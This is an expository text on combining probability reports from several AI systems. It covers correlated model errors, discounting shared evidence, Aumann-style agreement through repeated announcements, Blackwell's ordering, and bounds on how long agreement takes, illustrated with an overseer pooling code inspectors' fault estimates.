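If each forecaster's error has variance σ², the average of n independent forecasts has error variance σ²/n. When the errors have correlation ρ, the average is only as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n−1)ρ) independent forecasts, a figure known as the effective number. With a correlation of 0.6, ten forecasters have an effective number of 10/6.4, or about 1.6. A hundred have an effective number of about 1.66, and adding more can't raise it above 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

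For this calculation, a forecaster's error is the distance between its forecast and the best available probability, not the outcome. If two forecasters correctly give an event a probability of 0.7 and it doesn't happen, both miss the outcome by 0.7, but neither has made an error. The high correlation between models' football forecasts in *LLM-SoccerArena* doesn't measure shared error either, because good forecasters should agree about the same matches. Shared errors are easier to measure on questions with known answers.

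Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. 100 people had also labelled the pairs, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the most common human label. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones, while five models were already worth about 2.0.

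The panel's majority vote was correct 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On a second dataset the panel did clearly worse, at 77.7% against 84.2% for the best model. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the first 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would have been expected. Some of those 51 labels may be debatable, since Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed.

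Kohli found that established methods for reweighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would achieve, even with access to the correct answers. Douven's learned weights brought a larger improvement over the plain average, but they were applied to probabilities rather than votes. Weighting probabilities can tone down overconfident reports, which is probably part of why it helped. Votes don't include a confidence level, so reweighting them can't make this correction.

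*SynthAVE* (2026), a project that uses language models to label online shopping data, similarly reports that 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between two configurations' errors was 0.53 when they used models from the same family and 0.34 when they did not. The panel still outperformed every individual judge, so pooling can help even when the effective number of votes is low.

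Better models may share more of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, against 13%. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even those with different developers and architectures.

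*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion with a measure that adjusts for accuracy, since accurate models often agree even if their errors are independent. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. The measure divides the agreement above this chance level by the maximum possible agreement above it. For yes-or-no questions answered without probabilities, a match rate of 91% would score (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and distinguishes between different wrong answers. If the errors that remain in stronger models overlap more, an overseer gains less from adding a second strong model to the first.

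### Choosing models that make different mistakes

Using models from different companies is an obvious way to reduce shared errors, but the benefit can be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept the same one is

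p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept the same false claim 4.2% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%, while halving each model's error rate instead reduces it to 2.0%. A second model from a different family may therefore be a poor choice if it is less accurate, even if its errors are less correlated with the first model's.

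Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the rate of shared false acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

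An overseer can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give each model pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, because both have accepted the false one. Suppose two models accept the same false claim in 10 out of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The overseer can detect the shared error in those 6. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim, so the overseer cannot tell from their answers alone that they share an error.

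Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had more success by comparing how models write. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used a compression program to measure how much structure two models' answers shared. They repeated the comparison with the characters shuffled to remove the effects of the answers' length and the characters they contained. Pairs whose writing differed more by this measure chose the same wrong answer less often on separate benchmarks.

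Tieman and Markou then chose groups of five models with very different writing and took majority votes. These groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of similar ability. Correct answers rose from 71.6 to 72.4, and the remaining questions had no majority. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning removed fewer errors. Choosing models by their writing gives only a modest improvement, but it doesn't require questions with known answers. The groups voted on answers, so it is unclear whether this method would also improve pooled probabilities.

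### Discounting shared evidence

An overseer who can't avoid shared errors can allow for them in the pooling formula. Elahi and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of model pair and task, using openly available models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Two models each answer a question and state their confidence, then read each other's reasoning and revise. After a calibration step, each model's revised answer replaces its original only if its confidence has risen by more than a fitted threshold.

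If the two remaining answers agree, the basic rule adds their log-odds. Two reports of 0.8, each with log-odds of 1.39, have a sum of 2.77, which gives a probability of 0.94. If the answers differ, the rule keeps the more confident one and subtracts the other's log-odds from its log-odds. A report of 0.8 for one answer and 0.6 for another gives 0.73 for the first.

The 0.94 figure assumes even starting odds and independent evidence. Models that have debated share some of their evidence, so Elahi and colleagues multiply the combined log-odds by their discount factor. A factor of one half brings 0.94 back to 0.8. The gate may add to the overconfidence, since it keeps revised answers only when confidence has risen.

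On held-out data, the best discount factor was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. With a factor of 0.65, two reports of 0.8 combine to 0.86. When the models' confidence came from the probabilities of the words they generated, discounting lowered the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.100 to 0.055. Discounting doesn't change which answers are chosen, and it barely changes how they rank by confidence.

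The discount factor is closely related to the effective number of forecasters. Suppose that, given the answer, the evidence from n systems follows bell curves, is equally informative, and has the same correlation ρ between every pair. The correct factor is then 1/(1 + (n−1)ρ), which is the effective number divided by n. For two systems, a factor of 0.65 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54 and an effective number of 1.3.

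The fitted factor of 0.65 is also close to the 0.585 that Chen and colleagues derived from a worst-case argument.

When the starting odds are not even, the overseer should discount only the evidence, not the prior. For the proposed software change, the prior of 0.1 has log-odds of −2.20, and the reports of 0.3 and 0.4 lie 1.35 and 1.79 above it. Multiplying their total of 3.14 by 0.65 and adding the prior back gives −0.16, or a probability of 0.46, compared with 0.72 without the discount. An overseer who blocks changes above 0.5 would allow this one, but would block it with any factor above 0.70. The value of 0.65 comes from models that had just read each other's reasoning, and inspectors that read different files and never confer may need a factor closer to 1. The overseer can estimate the factor from past changes whose faults have since been found.

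## What does a system learn when another announces its probability?

An overseer can let the two code inspectors hear each other's probabilities before settling on one. Suppose both have found their warning signs, and the first announces 0.3. The second knows that the first reports 0.3 when it finds its sign and 0.08 when it doesn't, so it can be certain that the first found its sign. It combines this with its own finding and, if the two findings are independent given the answer, announces 0.72. The second would have announced 0.23 if it had found nothing, so the first infers that the second found its sign too and moves to 0.72 itself.

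An ideal listener uses the announced probability to infer what the speaker observed. It works out what probability the speaker would have announced after each possible observation, and rules out the observations that would have led to a different number. If several observations lead to the same number, the listener can't tell them apart. Compromise, by contrast, would have brought the systems' initial 0.3 and 0.4 to something in between.

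Economists represent this reasoning with information partitions, which Liang (2022) explains in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*. A system's partition divides all possible states of the world into cells that don't overlap. The system learns which cell contains the true state, but it can't distinguish between states in the same cell. For the code inspectors there are eight states, because each of the two signs may be present or absent and the change may be faulty or sound. The first system's partition has two cells, one for the four states with its sign and one for the four without.

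A system's probability for an event is the share of its cell's prior probability that belongs to states where the event happens. When the first system announces a number, the second keeps only the states in its own cell at which the first would have announced that number. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, write this as

Q′(ω) = Q(ω) ∩ {ω′ : p(ω′) = p(ω)}

where ω is the true state, Q(ω) is the listener's cell before the announcement, Q′(ω) is its cell afterwards, and p(ω) is the number the speaker announces in state ω.

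The listener needs to know the speaker's partition, but Liang points out that this assumption is weaker than it looks, because uncertainty about the partition can be made part of the state. Suppose two observers of the coin of unknown bias have each seen a flip land heads. Neither knows whether they saw the same flip, and both give that a probability of 1/2. One announces a probability of 2/3 that the coin will land heads tomorrow. Two sightings of heads are more likely if there was one flip (1/2) than if there were two (1/3), so the other observer raises its probability of a single flip to 3/5. Its probability of heads tomorrow becomes 3/5 × 2/3 + 2/5 × 3/4, or 0.7.

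### A repeated number can be informative

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, studied what happens when two ideal reasoners with a common prior keep announcing and revising their probabilities. Liang illustrates their result with nine equally likely states, 1 to 9. The event happens in states 3 and 4. The first system's cells are {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}, and the second's are {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}. The true state is 1, so the event does not happen, though neither system knows this. If the systems take turns, the exchange goes as follows.

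| Announcement | States it rules out | What the speaker would have said there | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Second system: 1/2 | 5, 6 | 0 | 1 to 4 |
| First system: 1/3 | 4 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Second system: 1/3 | none | – | 1 to 3 |

Neither system learns anything new about the state from the other's first announcement. The second system already knows that the state is from 1 to 4, so the first must hold the cell {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}, and it would announce 1/3 in either case. The first system, holding {1,2,3}, can likewise predict that the second will announce 1/2.

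The second system's 1/2 still changes what it can learn from the first system's next number. If the first system held {4,5,6}, receiving 1/2 would leave it with only state 4, and its probability would rise to 1. When it repeats 1/3 instead, the second system can rule out state 4 and lowers its own probability from 1/2 to 1/3. Just before that, the second system gave a 1/4 chance that the first would announce 1 and a 3/4 chance that it would announce 1/3. The average of 1 and 1/3, weighted by those chances, is 1/2, which was the second system's own probability at the time.

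In Liang's version, both systems announce their probabilities at the same time. They announce 1/3 and 1/2 in the first round and repeat them in the second. The system that said 1/2 changes to 1/3 in the third round. Someone checking only whether the numbers changed would conclude after the second round that the exchange was stuck.

Two systems that already agree may still learn more by repeating their probabilities. *Rational Dialogues* describes an exchange in which two ideal reasoners make a total of four announcements of 1/4 and then both move to 3/4. The first announcement reveals nothing, because the speaker would have said 1/4 whatever it had seen. Each of the next three rules out cases in which the speaker would by then have been certain whether the event occurred. In the cases that remain, the event has a probability of 3/4. An overseer who stopped the exchange as soon as the numbers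 matched would have acted on 1/4. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis add that silence can be treated as a repetition of the speaker's last number.

### Announcing probabilities or recommendations

Systems that work together often exchange only their recommended actions, such as "block" or "release". *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can lose. In a version of the paper's simplest example, a change is faulty only if each of two files contains half of a bug. Both halves are present in 22% of changes, only the first in 26%, only the second in 26%, and neither in 26%. Each system reads one file and recommends blocking if the probability of a fault is above 0.5.

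If the first system finds its half of the bug, it assigns a probability of 0.22/0.48, or 0.46, to a fault. If it doesn't, it assigns a probability of 0. It recommends release in both cases, so the second system can't learn from the recommendation whether the first found its half. It could learn this from the probability. If the second system has found the other half and receives 0.46, it can conclude that the change is faulty.

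Shi and colleagues' main example, called chained parity, extends this over many rounds. There are K hidden bits b₁, b₂, …, b_K, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The first system sees the odd-numbered bits and the second sees the even-numbered ones. Let Sⱼ be the product of the first j bits. The full-information probability is

1/2 + α₁S₁ + α₂S₂ + … + α_K S_K

where the weights α are positive and add up to less than 1/2. In effect there are K clues. The first bit gives the direction of the first clue, and each later bit shows whether the next clue points the same way as the one before it (+1) or the opposite way (−1). A system that knows the third bit but not the second can't tell which way the third clue points.

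The three clues have weights of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 and bits of +1, −1 and +1. The first clue points toward a fault and the other two point away from it. The table compares exchanging probabilities with exchanging recommendations, using a threshold of 0.5.

| Round | Speaker | Probability announced | Decision it implies | Recommendation, if only recommendations are exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
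| 1 | First system | 0.70 | Block | Block |
| 2 | Second system | 0.55 | Block | Block |
| 3 | First system | 0.45 | Release | Block |

When the systems exchange probabilities, each round adds one clue. The second system receives 0.70, infers that the first clue points toward a fault, and uses its own bit to find the direction of the second clue. It cannot tell which way the third clue points, so that clue averages out to zero. When the first system receives 0.55 instead of 0.85, it infers the second bit and can then use the third. Shi and colleagues prove that this continues down a chain of any length, so the last announcement equals the full-information probability.

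They also prove that recommendations stall after the first bit whenever the first weight is larger than the second. The second system's evidence can weaken the case for blocking from 0.70 to 0.55 but can't overturn it. The second system therefore recommends blocking whichever bit it holds, so the first system learns nothing from the recommendation, and further rounds don't help. With these three weights, the recommendation is wrong in a quarter of cases, namely those in which the second bit is −1 and the third is +1.

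The theorem also shows how much each round improves accuracy. The expected Brier score after round k exceeds the best possible score by the sum of the squares of the remaining weights. In the three-bit example, the score is 0.25 before any announcement, then 0.21, 0.1875 and 0.1775 after successive rounds. A listener who hears only recommendations stays at 0.21.

A system that remembers only the latest announcement can still misinterpret the evidence. In the theorem each speaker hears just the previous announcement, so Shi and colleagues require that different sets of clues never add up to the same probability. Suppose the first three weights are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The exchanges 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 both end at 0.5, but the third clue points toward a fault in the first exchange and away from it in the second. The second system needs to know that direction to interpret its next bit,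 and can work it out only from the earlier announcements. Rounding also loses information. If the weights are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, each announcement from the seventh round onward moves the probability by less than 0.004, so systems that report two decimal places will lose some of the evidence.

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions by training small transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, on a 30-bit version of the task. They trained a new network for each round, so information from earlier rounds could reach it only through the messages. Over five rounds, the networks that exchanged probabilities improved as predicted, while those that exchanged recommendations stalled.

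The advantage of announcing probabilities depends on the listener knowing how the reported numbers relate to the speaker's actual probabilities. Suppose that in the three-bit example all the bits are +1, so the full-information probability is 0.95, but each system reports a number only half as far from 0.5 as its actual probability. The first system reports 0.60 instead of 0.70. The second knows that an accurate report could only be 0.70 or 0.30, picks 0.70 because it is closer to 0.60, and infers the first bit correctly. Its own probability is now 0.85, which it reports as 0.675. The first system expects an accurate report of either 0.85 or 0.55. Since 0.675 is closer to 0.55, it infers the wrong value for the second bit and ends at 0.45.

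An overseer can use past records to undo this kind of distortion, as it would for a single system's reports, but it has to look up each report together with the announcement before it. Shi and colleagues prove that this recovers the correct probability if the previous announcement was correct and the distortion never turns two different probabilities into the same report. In the example, the overseer would learn from the records that a report of 0.675 after a correct announcement of 0.70 means 0.85.

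### What the overseer should take from the exchange

An overseer who knows the prior and hears every announcement can make the same inferences as the systems. Kong and Schoenebeck include such an observer, with no private information, in their analysis. In the nine-state example, the observer starts with a probability of 2/9. The first announcement leaves six states, and the event happens in two of them, so the observer's probability rises to 1/3. The second leaves four states and a probability of 1/2, and the third leaves three states and a probability of 1/3. After each announcement, the observer's probability equals the number just announced.

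In general, if the systems are ideal reasoners, an overseer who knows only what was announced should adopt the last speaker's probability, p. The last speaker's private information may differ among the situations in which the overseer would have heard the same exchange, but its posterior is p in all of them. The event therefore happens in a fraction p of the cases for each thing the speaker might have seen, and so in a fraction p of all the cases together.

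Averaging the systems' final numbers can't improve on the result of the exchange. If the exchange has settled, the numbers are equal and the average changes nothing. If it hasn't, averaging mixes in an earlier number that the last speaker has already taken into account. Suppose the code inspectors stop after announcing 0.3 and 0.72. The average is 0.51, but the right answer is 0.72. The product rule gives 0.91, which is too high because the rule counts the first system's finding twice.

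The argument requires the last speaker to have heard everything the overseer has heard. When two systems announce simultaneously, neither has used the other's latest number. In the nine-state example, simultaneous announcements of 1/3 and 1/2 leave states 1 to 4 possible, so the overseer should say 1/2, whereas averaging the announcements gives 5/12. An overseer with its own evidence, such as a test result the systems never saw, must also combine it with the last announcement.

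Kong and Schoenebeck use mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the event, to measure how much the announcements reveal. They prove that another announcement never lowers it. This holds on average over all possible exchanges, but a particular exchange can leave the overseer less certain. In the nine-state example, the observer's probability rises from 2/9 to 1/3 and then to 1/2, where uncertainty is greatest. Its Brier score, averaged over all nine states, still improves with each of the first three announcements, from 0.173 to 0.148, 0.111 and 0.074.

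An overseer who doesn't know the prior or the partitions can tell very little from the announced probabilities alone. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that almost any finite sequence of announcements could have come from two ideal reasoners, however much the numbers jump. The only exceptions are sequences in which one system announces 0 or 1 and the other does not immediately agree.

The required prior can be built by working backwards from the end of the exchange. Adding an earlier announcement of 0.9, for example, means adding states to each of the speaker's cells until every cell gives 0.9, so that the announcement reveals nothing. The other system can recognise the added states and would announce 0 or 1 in them. Any other announcement from it rules them all out, and the rest of the exchange proceeds as before. Strange-looking numbers therefore do not by themselves prove faulty reasoning,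 but such a prior may be very contrived, so an overseer with some idea of what the systems could have seen may still have grounds for suspicion.

### Why a summary is never worth more than the evidence

In the mathematician David Blackwell's ordering, one source of information ranks at least as high as another if it is at least as useful for every decision and every prior. By Blackwell's theorem, as Liang presents it, this is true exactly when the second source is a garbling of the first. A garbling is a source that someone could produce from the original without learning anything more about the world, for instance by forgetting part of it or adding random noise.

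One half of the theorem is that having the original evidence can't leave anyone worse off than having a garbled version, because they can produce the garbled version themselves and act on that. The other half is that if one source is not a garbling of another, the first is more useful than the second for at least one decision.

Suppose half of all changes are faulty and a test gives the right verdict 75% of the time. One run of the test is a garbling of two independent runs, because ignoring the second run leaves only the first. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the second run doesn't improve the decision. When the verdicts agree, the decision stays the same, and when they differ, the probability of a fault returns to 0.5, where blocking and releasing the change are equally good. The decision is therefore right 75% of the time with one run or two. If blocking a sound change is four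 times as bad as releasing a faulty one, the probability needed to justify blocking rises from 0.5 to 0.8. One run can't raise the probability above 0.75, so it can't affect the decision, but two runs that both indicate a fault raise it to 0.9.

An announced probability summarizes the speaker's evidence and can leave out some of the information in it, and a recommendation can leave out still more. For an overseer with no other information, the probability is as useful as the evidence, because the best decision depends only on how likely the event is. The omitted information can matter when the listener has evidence of its own to combine with the announcement. In the earlier example of two files whose date formats might not match, an announcement of 0.5 leaves out the format, which is all the other system needs.

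A source that ranks lower in Blackwell's ordering can still add information to a higher-ranked one. Liang gives an example with two noisy measurements of the same quantity, the second noisier than the first. The second adds information if its noise is independent of the first's, but not if it is just the first measurement with more noise added. Likewise, a weaker AI system can be useful to the overseer, provided it isn't merely working from the stronger system's findings.

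*Multi-agent decision making* (2026) applies the ordering to voting and debate among language models, and shows that neither can be more informative than all the agents' private information combined. It therefore treats the answer that is most probable given all that information as the best any such procedure could choose. Its method approximates that choice by multiplying the agents' estimated posteriors, and it outperformed existing voting and debate methods on six question-answering benchmarks.

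Blackwell's theorem assumes a recipient that can make full use of whatever it receives. Real systems may not. In maze experiments by Shi and colleagues, two language models did better with their partner's corrected probabilities than with its full written response.

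## Do repeated announcements stop changing, and how soon?

Two ideal reasoners with a common prior who keep announcing their probabilities eventually reach the same probability and stop changing it. The code inspectors need only two announcements to settle on 0.72, but other exchanges take much longer.

### Why the final probabilities are equal

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. For example, two people who witness an event and see each other there have common knowledge of it.

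The proof uses the common-knowledge partition. We build the cell M of this partition by starting with the true state and repeatedly adding every state that either system can't distinguish from one already included, until there are none left to add. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every state in M.

Suppose it is common knowledge that the first system gives event A a probability of q₁. M consists of whole cells of the first system's partition, and A has probability q₁ within each of them. The probability of A within M is an average over these cells, so

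P(A | M) = q₁

M also consists of whole cells of the second system's partition, so the same averaging gives P(A | M) = q₂. Both systems start from the same prior, so P(A | M) is the same for both, and q₁ = q₂.

Two systems can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In Aumann's example there are four equally likely states, a, b, c and d, and the event happens in a and d. The first system can tell only whether the state is in {a, b} or {c, d}. The second can tell only whether the state is d. If the true state is a, the first system's probability is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3. Each knows the other's probability, because the first's is 1/2 in every state and the second's is 1/3 in both a and b. But the second system can't rule out c, and in c the first would not know whether the second's probability was 1/3 or 1.

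Announcing the numbers removes this doubt. When the second system announces 1/3, it rules out d for everyone. If the state were c, the first system could then identify the state and would announce 0. It announces 1/2 again instead, so the second system rules out c and also moves to 1/2.

### Why the announcements settle

Aumann's theorem applies once the probabilities are common knowledge, but it doesn't show that talking will make them so. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that repeated announcements make the probabilities common knowledge if the number of possible states is finite. An announcement can split the cells of the listener's partition but never merges them, and with finitely many states the cells can split only finitely many times. Eventually both systems take a turn and neither announcement rules out any state for the listener, whatever the true state is. From then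 on, anyone could predict the next announcement from the earlier ones. The probabilities are therefore common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

Aumann gives the example of the coin of unknown bias. One person sees three heads and a tail, the other sees three tails and a head, and neither knows how many tosses the other saw. They announce probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, the same as if the first had seen only one head and the second only one tail. Each may at first give more weight to their own tosses, so the first revision may not make them agree. If they keep announcing their revised probabilities, they will eventually agree.

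Counting the possible splits gives a limit on the number of rounds. Mossel and Tamuz (2014) show in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* that if there are M possible combinations of private observations, no system changes its announcement more than M times, and n systems settle within nM rounds. This limit is often too large to be useful. If two systems each learn the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, there are about a trillion combinations.

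Some exchanges get longer as the number of possible observations grows. In an example adapted from *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), two systems each receive a whole number from 1 to 100. The numbers are either equal or one apart, and the systems must determine which. Suppose that any particular equal pair, such as 30 and 30, is 1.5 times as likely as any particular unequal pair, such as 30 and 31. A system holding a number from 2 to 99 puts the probability that the numbers are equal at 1.5/3.5, or 0.43. A system holding 1 or 100 has only one neighbouring number, so its probability is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6.

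If both systems hold 30 and announce at the same time, the first pair of 0.43s rules out only the numbers 1 and 100, and the next pair rules out 2 and 99. Both systems announce 0.43 for 29 rounds, then 0.6, and then 1. In the original version, they announce only a best guess, "equal" or "different". This reveals exactly as much here, so they agree on "different" for 29 rounds and then both switch to "equal". Bedaywi and colleagues therefore distinguish agreement from lasting agreement, which further announcements can't change. The systems could have finished in one round by saying whether their numbers were odd or even.

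Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also showed that two systems can repeat the same conflicting probabilities for any chosen number of rounds before they agree. The exchange is over only when each system would make the same announcement for every observation it could have made, given the announcements so far.

### How much the numbers can move

The announcements of ideal reasoners form a martingale, a sequence in which the expected next value, given everything so far, equals the current value. If an outside observer who adopts each announcement as its own probability expected the next one to be higher on average, its current probability would already be too low. For example, after the first inspector announces 0.3, the second will announce 0.72 with probability 0.15 and 0.23 with probability 0.85, which averages 0.3.

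In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that people seldom talk the way ideal reasoners with a common prior would. Suppose Bob says there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks the chance is 90%. If both were such reasoners, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she should not expect him to move only part of the way toward her estimate.

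The martingale property limits how much the numbers can move. Let p₀ be the prior and pₜ the t-th announcement, and let E stand for the average over all the cases that the prior allows. Since pₜ is the expected value of pₜ₊₁, the average of pₜpₜ₊₁ equals the average of pₜ². Expanding the square then gives

E[(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²] = E[pₜ₊₁²] − E[pₜ²]

Adding these terms over T announcements leaves only E[p_T²] − p₀², because the rest cancel. A probability's square is never larger than the probability itself, and the average of p_T is p₀, so the expected total of the squared changes is at most p₀ − p₀², or p₀(1 − p₀). This bound is 0.09 for a prior of 0.1 and is never more than 1/4.

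*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) illustrates the rule with someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and tracks the probability that both land heads. The probability starts at 1/4. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0 and stays there, for a total squared change of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which reaches the limit of 1/4 × 3/4 because the tosses remove all the uncertainty. The total squared change in the two code inspectors' announcements averages only about 0.013 out of a possible 0.09, because their evidence leaves most of the uncertainty in place.

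The limit on squared changes also restricts how many rounds can bring large changes, counting each announcement as a round. If a round has a chance above δ of a change larger than ε, it adds more than δε² to the expected total. Since the total is at most 1/4, there can be at most

1/(4δε²)

such rounds. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 500 rounds. If the systems start from a prior of 0.1, it is 180.

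The change from one announcement to the next is also the gap between the two systems, since it is the difference between the probability one has just announced and the probability the other now holds. So at some point in the first 501 announcements, there must be at least a 95% chance that their probabilities are within 0.1 of each other, however much private information the systems have.

Typical exchanges are much shorter. Kong and Schoenebeck show that when the evidence is independent given the answer, exact announcements stop changing once every system has spoken. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that for almost every prior, a single exchange of exact probabilities is enough. An exchange can be long only if different observations lead to the same number, which is rare when the numbers are exact but common when systems round them.

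An exchange can last more than 500 rounds, because the bound leaves out rounds with only a small chance of a large change, and there can be any number of those. In the example with numbers from 1 to 100, every round has less than a 5% chance of moving either system by more than 0.1, so none counts toward the 500. With numbers up to a million, the systems could announce 0.43 to each other hundreds of thousands of times before anything changed.

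The squared changes in a single exchange can also add up to more than the limit on the average, but large totals are rare. If the average total is at most 1/4, the chance of a total of 5 or more is at most 5%. For a prior of 1/2, Augenblick and Rabin lowered this threshold from 5 to 2.07, and their simulations suggest that the true threshold is about 1.3. Almost any finite sequence of announcements could have come from ideal reasoners, but an overseer has good reason to distrust a log in which the probability changes by 0.5 more than twenty times.

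An overseer with many logs can run a sharper test without knowing what information anyone had seen. For ideal reasoners, the squared changes in a stated probability p add up, on average, to the fall in p(1 − p), a measure of uncertainty, between the start and the end. Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to more than 3,000 people who revised their own forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events over time. The forecasts moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified.

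### How long the worst exchanges take

Aaronson showed that two ideal reasoners who exchange probabilities come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. This was the opposite of his initial conjecture, that honest, rational people might fail to agree because the conversation would take absurdly long. The proof is similar to the one above, with a slightly looser limit on the total. For most questions that depend on two n-bit observations, getting within 0.1 of the right answer takes a number of bits proportional to n. Agreement takes less communication because the systems only have to be close to each other, not to the right answer.

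Aaronson also constructed a case in which exchanging probabilities takes nearly this long. One system holds bits x₁, x₂, … and the other holds y₁, y₂, …, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The full-information probability is

1/2 + 2ε(x₁ + x₁y₁ + y₁x₂ + x₂y₂ + …)

cut off at 0 and 1. As in chained parity, each announcement reveals a bit that the listener needs in order to use its own next bit. Here, though, every term has the same size. When the first system announces its probability, the second learns x₁ and can work out x₁y₁, which puts it 2ε away from the first. Its reply reveals y₁, the first system can now work out y₁x₂, and a new gap of 2ε opens.

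The gaps keep appearing until no bits are left. The steps go up and down at random and partly cancel, so the probability can take close to 1/ε² steps before it is likely to reach 0 or 1. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.5, Aaronson's construction forces about 1,900 announcements, while the upper bound derived above is 500,000. Both figures roughly quadruple when ε is halved.

A different procedure, which Aaronson calls the attenuated protocol, needs only two messages in this case. Each system sends its first k bits in one message but replaces some of them with coin tosses, rarely at the start of the list and always by the end. Stopping a normal exchange would leave one term of size 2ε that only one system could work out. Replacing bits more and more often spreads this gap over k terms of size 2ε/k, and their random signs mostly cancel. For δ = 0.05, about 30 bits from each system are enough, however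 small ε is. But the systems agree sooner because they share less. Every bit after the thirtieth stays private, so the method does not suit an overseer who wants the full-information probability.

A much faster procedure for reaching agreement may exist. The best lower bound Aaronson could prove for every procedure grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

### Coarse messages

The systems can send coarse messages instead of exact probabilities. In another of Aaronson's protocols, each system compares its probability with that of an imaginary observer who sees only the messages. Both systems can calculate the observer's probability. On its turn, a system sends "high" if its probability is more than ε/4 above the observer's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise.

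With ε = 0.1, the margin is 0.025. Before the code inspectors speak, the observer's probability is 0.1. If the first inspector found its warning sign, its probability is 0.3 and it says "high". If it found nothing, its probability is 0.08 and it says "medium". Hearing "high" therefore tells the observer that the first inspector found its sign, and the observer moves to 0.3. The second inspector's probability is now 0.72 or 0.23, depending on what it found, and it says "high" or "low" accordingly. In this case the coarse messages reveal as much as the exact numbers would.

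These messages also avoid the stall that recommendations caused in the three-clue example of chained parity. The second system recommends "block" at both 0.85 and 0.55, but compared with an observer at 0.70, it reports "high" at 0.85 and "low" at 0.55.

Each "high" or "low" moves the observer by more than ε/4. If the systems are more than ε apart, at least one of them is more than ε/2 from the observer, so they can't both say "medium" unless hearing the first message brings the second system closer. That shift also uses up some of the limited squared movement. The number of messages is therefore still of order 1/(δε²), though the constant in Aaronson's proof, which he did not try to reduce, is 3,072. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the proof guarantees agreement only within about six million messages.

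*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) shows that systems can also agree quickly when they estimate several quantities at once and announce only the action they would take. The number of rounds they need does not grow with the number of quantities.

### Three or more systems

When several systems talk, each may hear only some of the others. Parikh and Krasucki had already shown that ideal reasoners with a common prior still agree after finitely many messages, as long as information can travel from every system to every other and no link falls permanently silent. Aaronson found an order of speaking that needs a number of messages of order

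Nd²/(δε²)

where N is the number of systems and d is the largest number of links that separates any two of them. For ten systems that all communicate through one of their number, d is 2 and Nd² is 40. For ten systems in a line, d is 9 and Nd² is 810. The layout matters this much because a large gap between distant systems can consist of many small gaps between neighbours, and the proof counts squared gaps.

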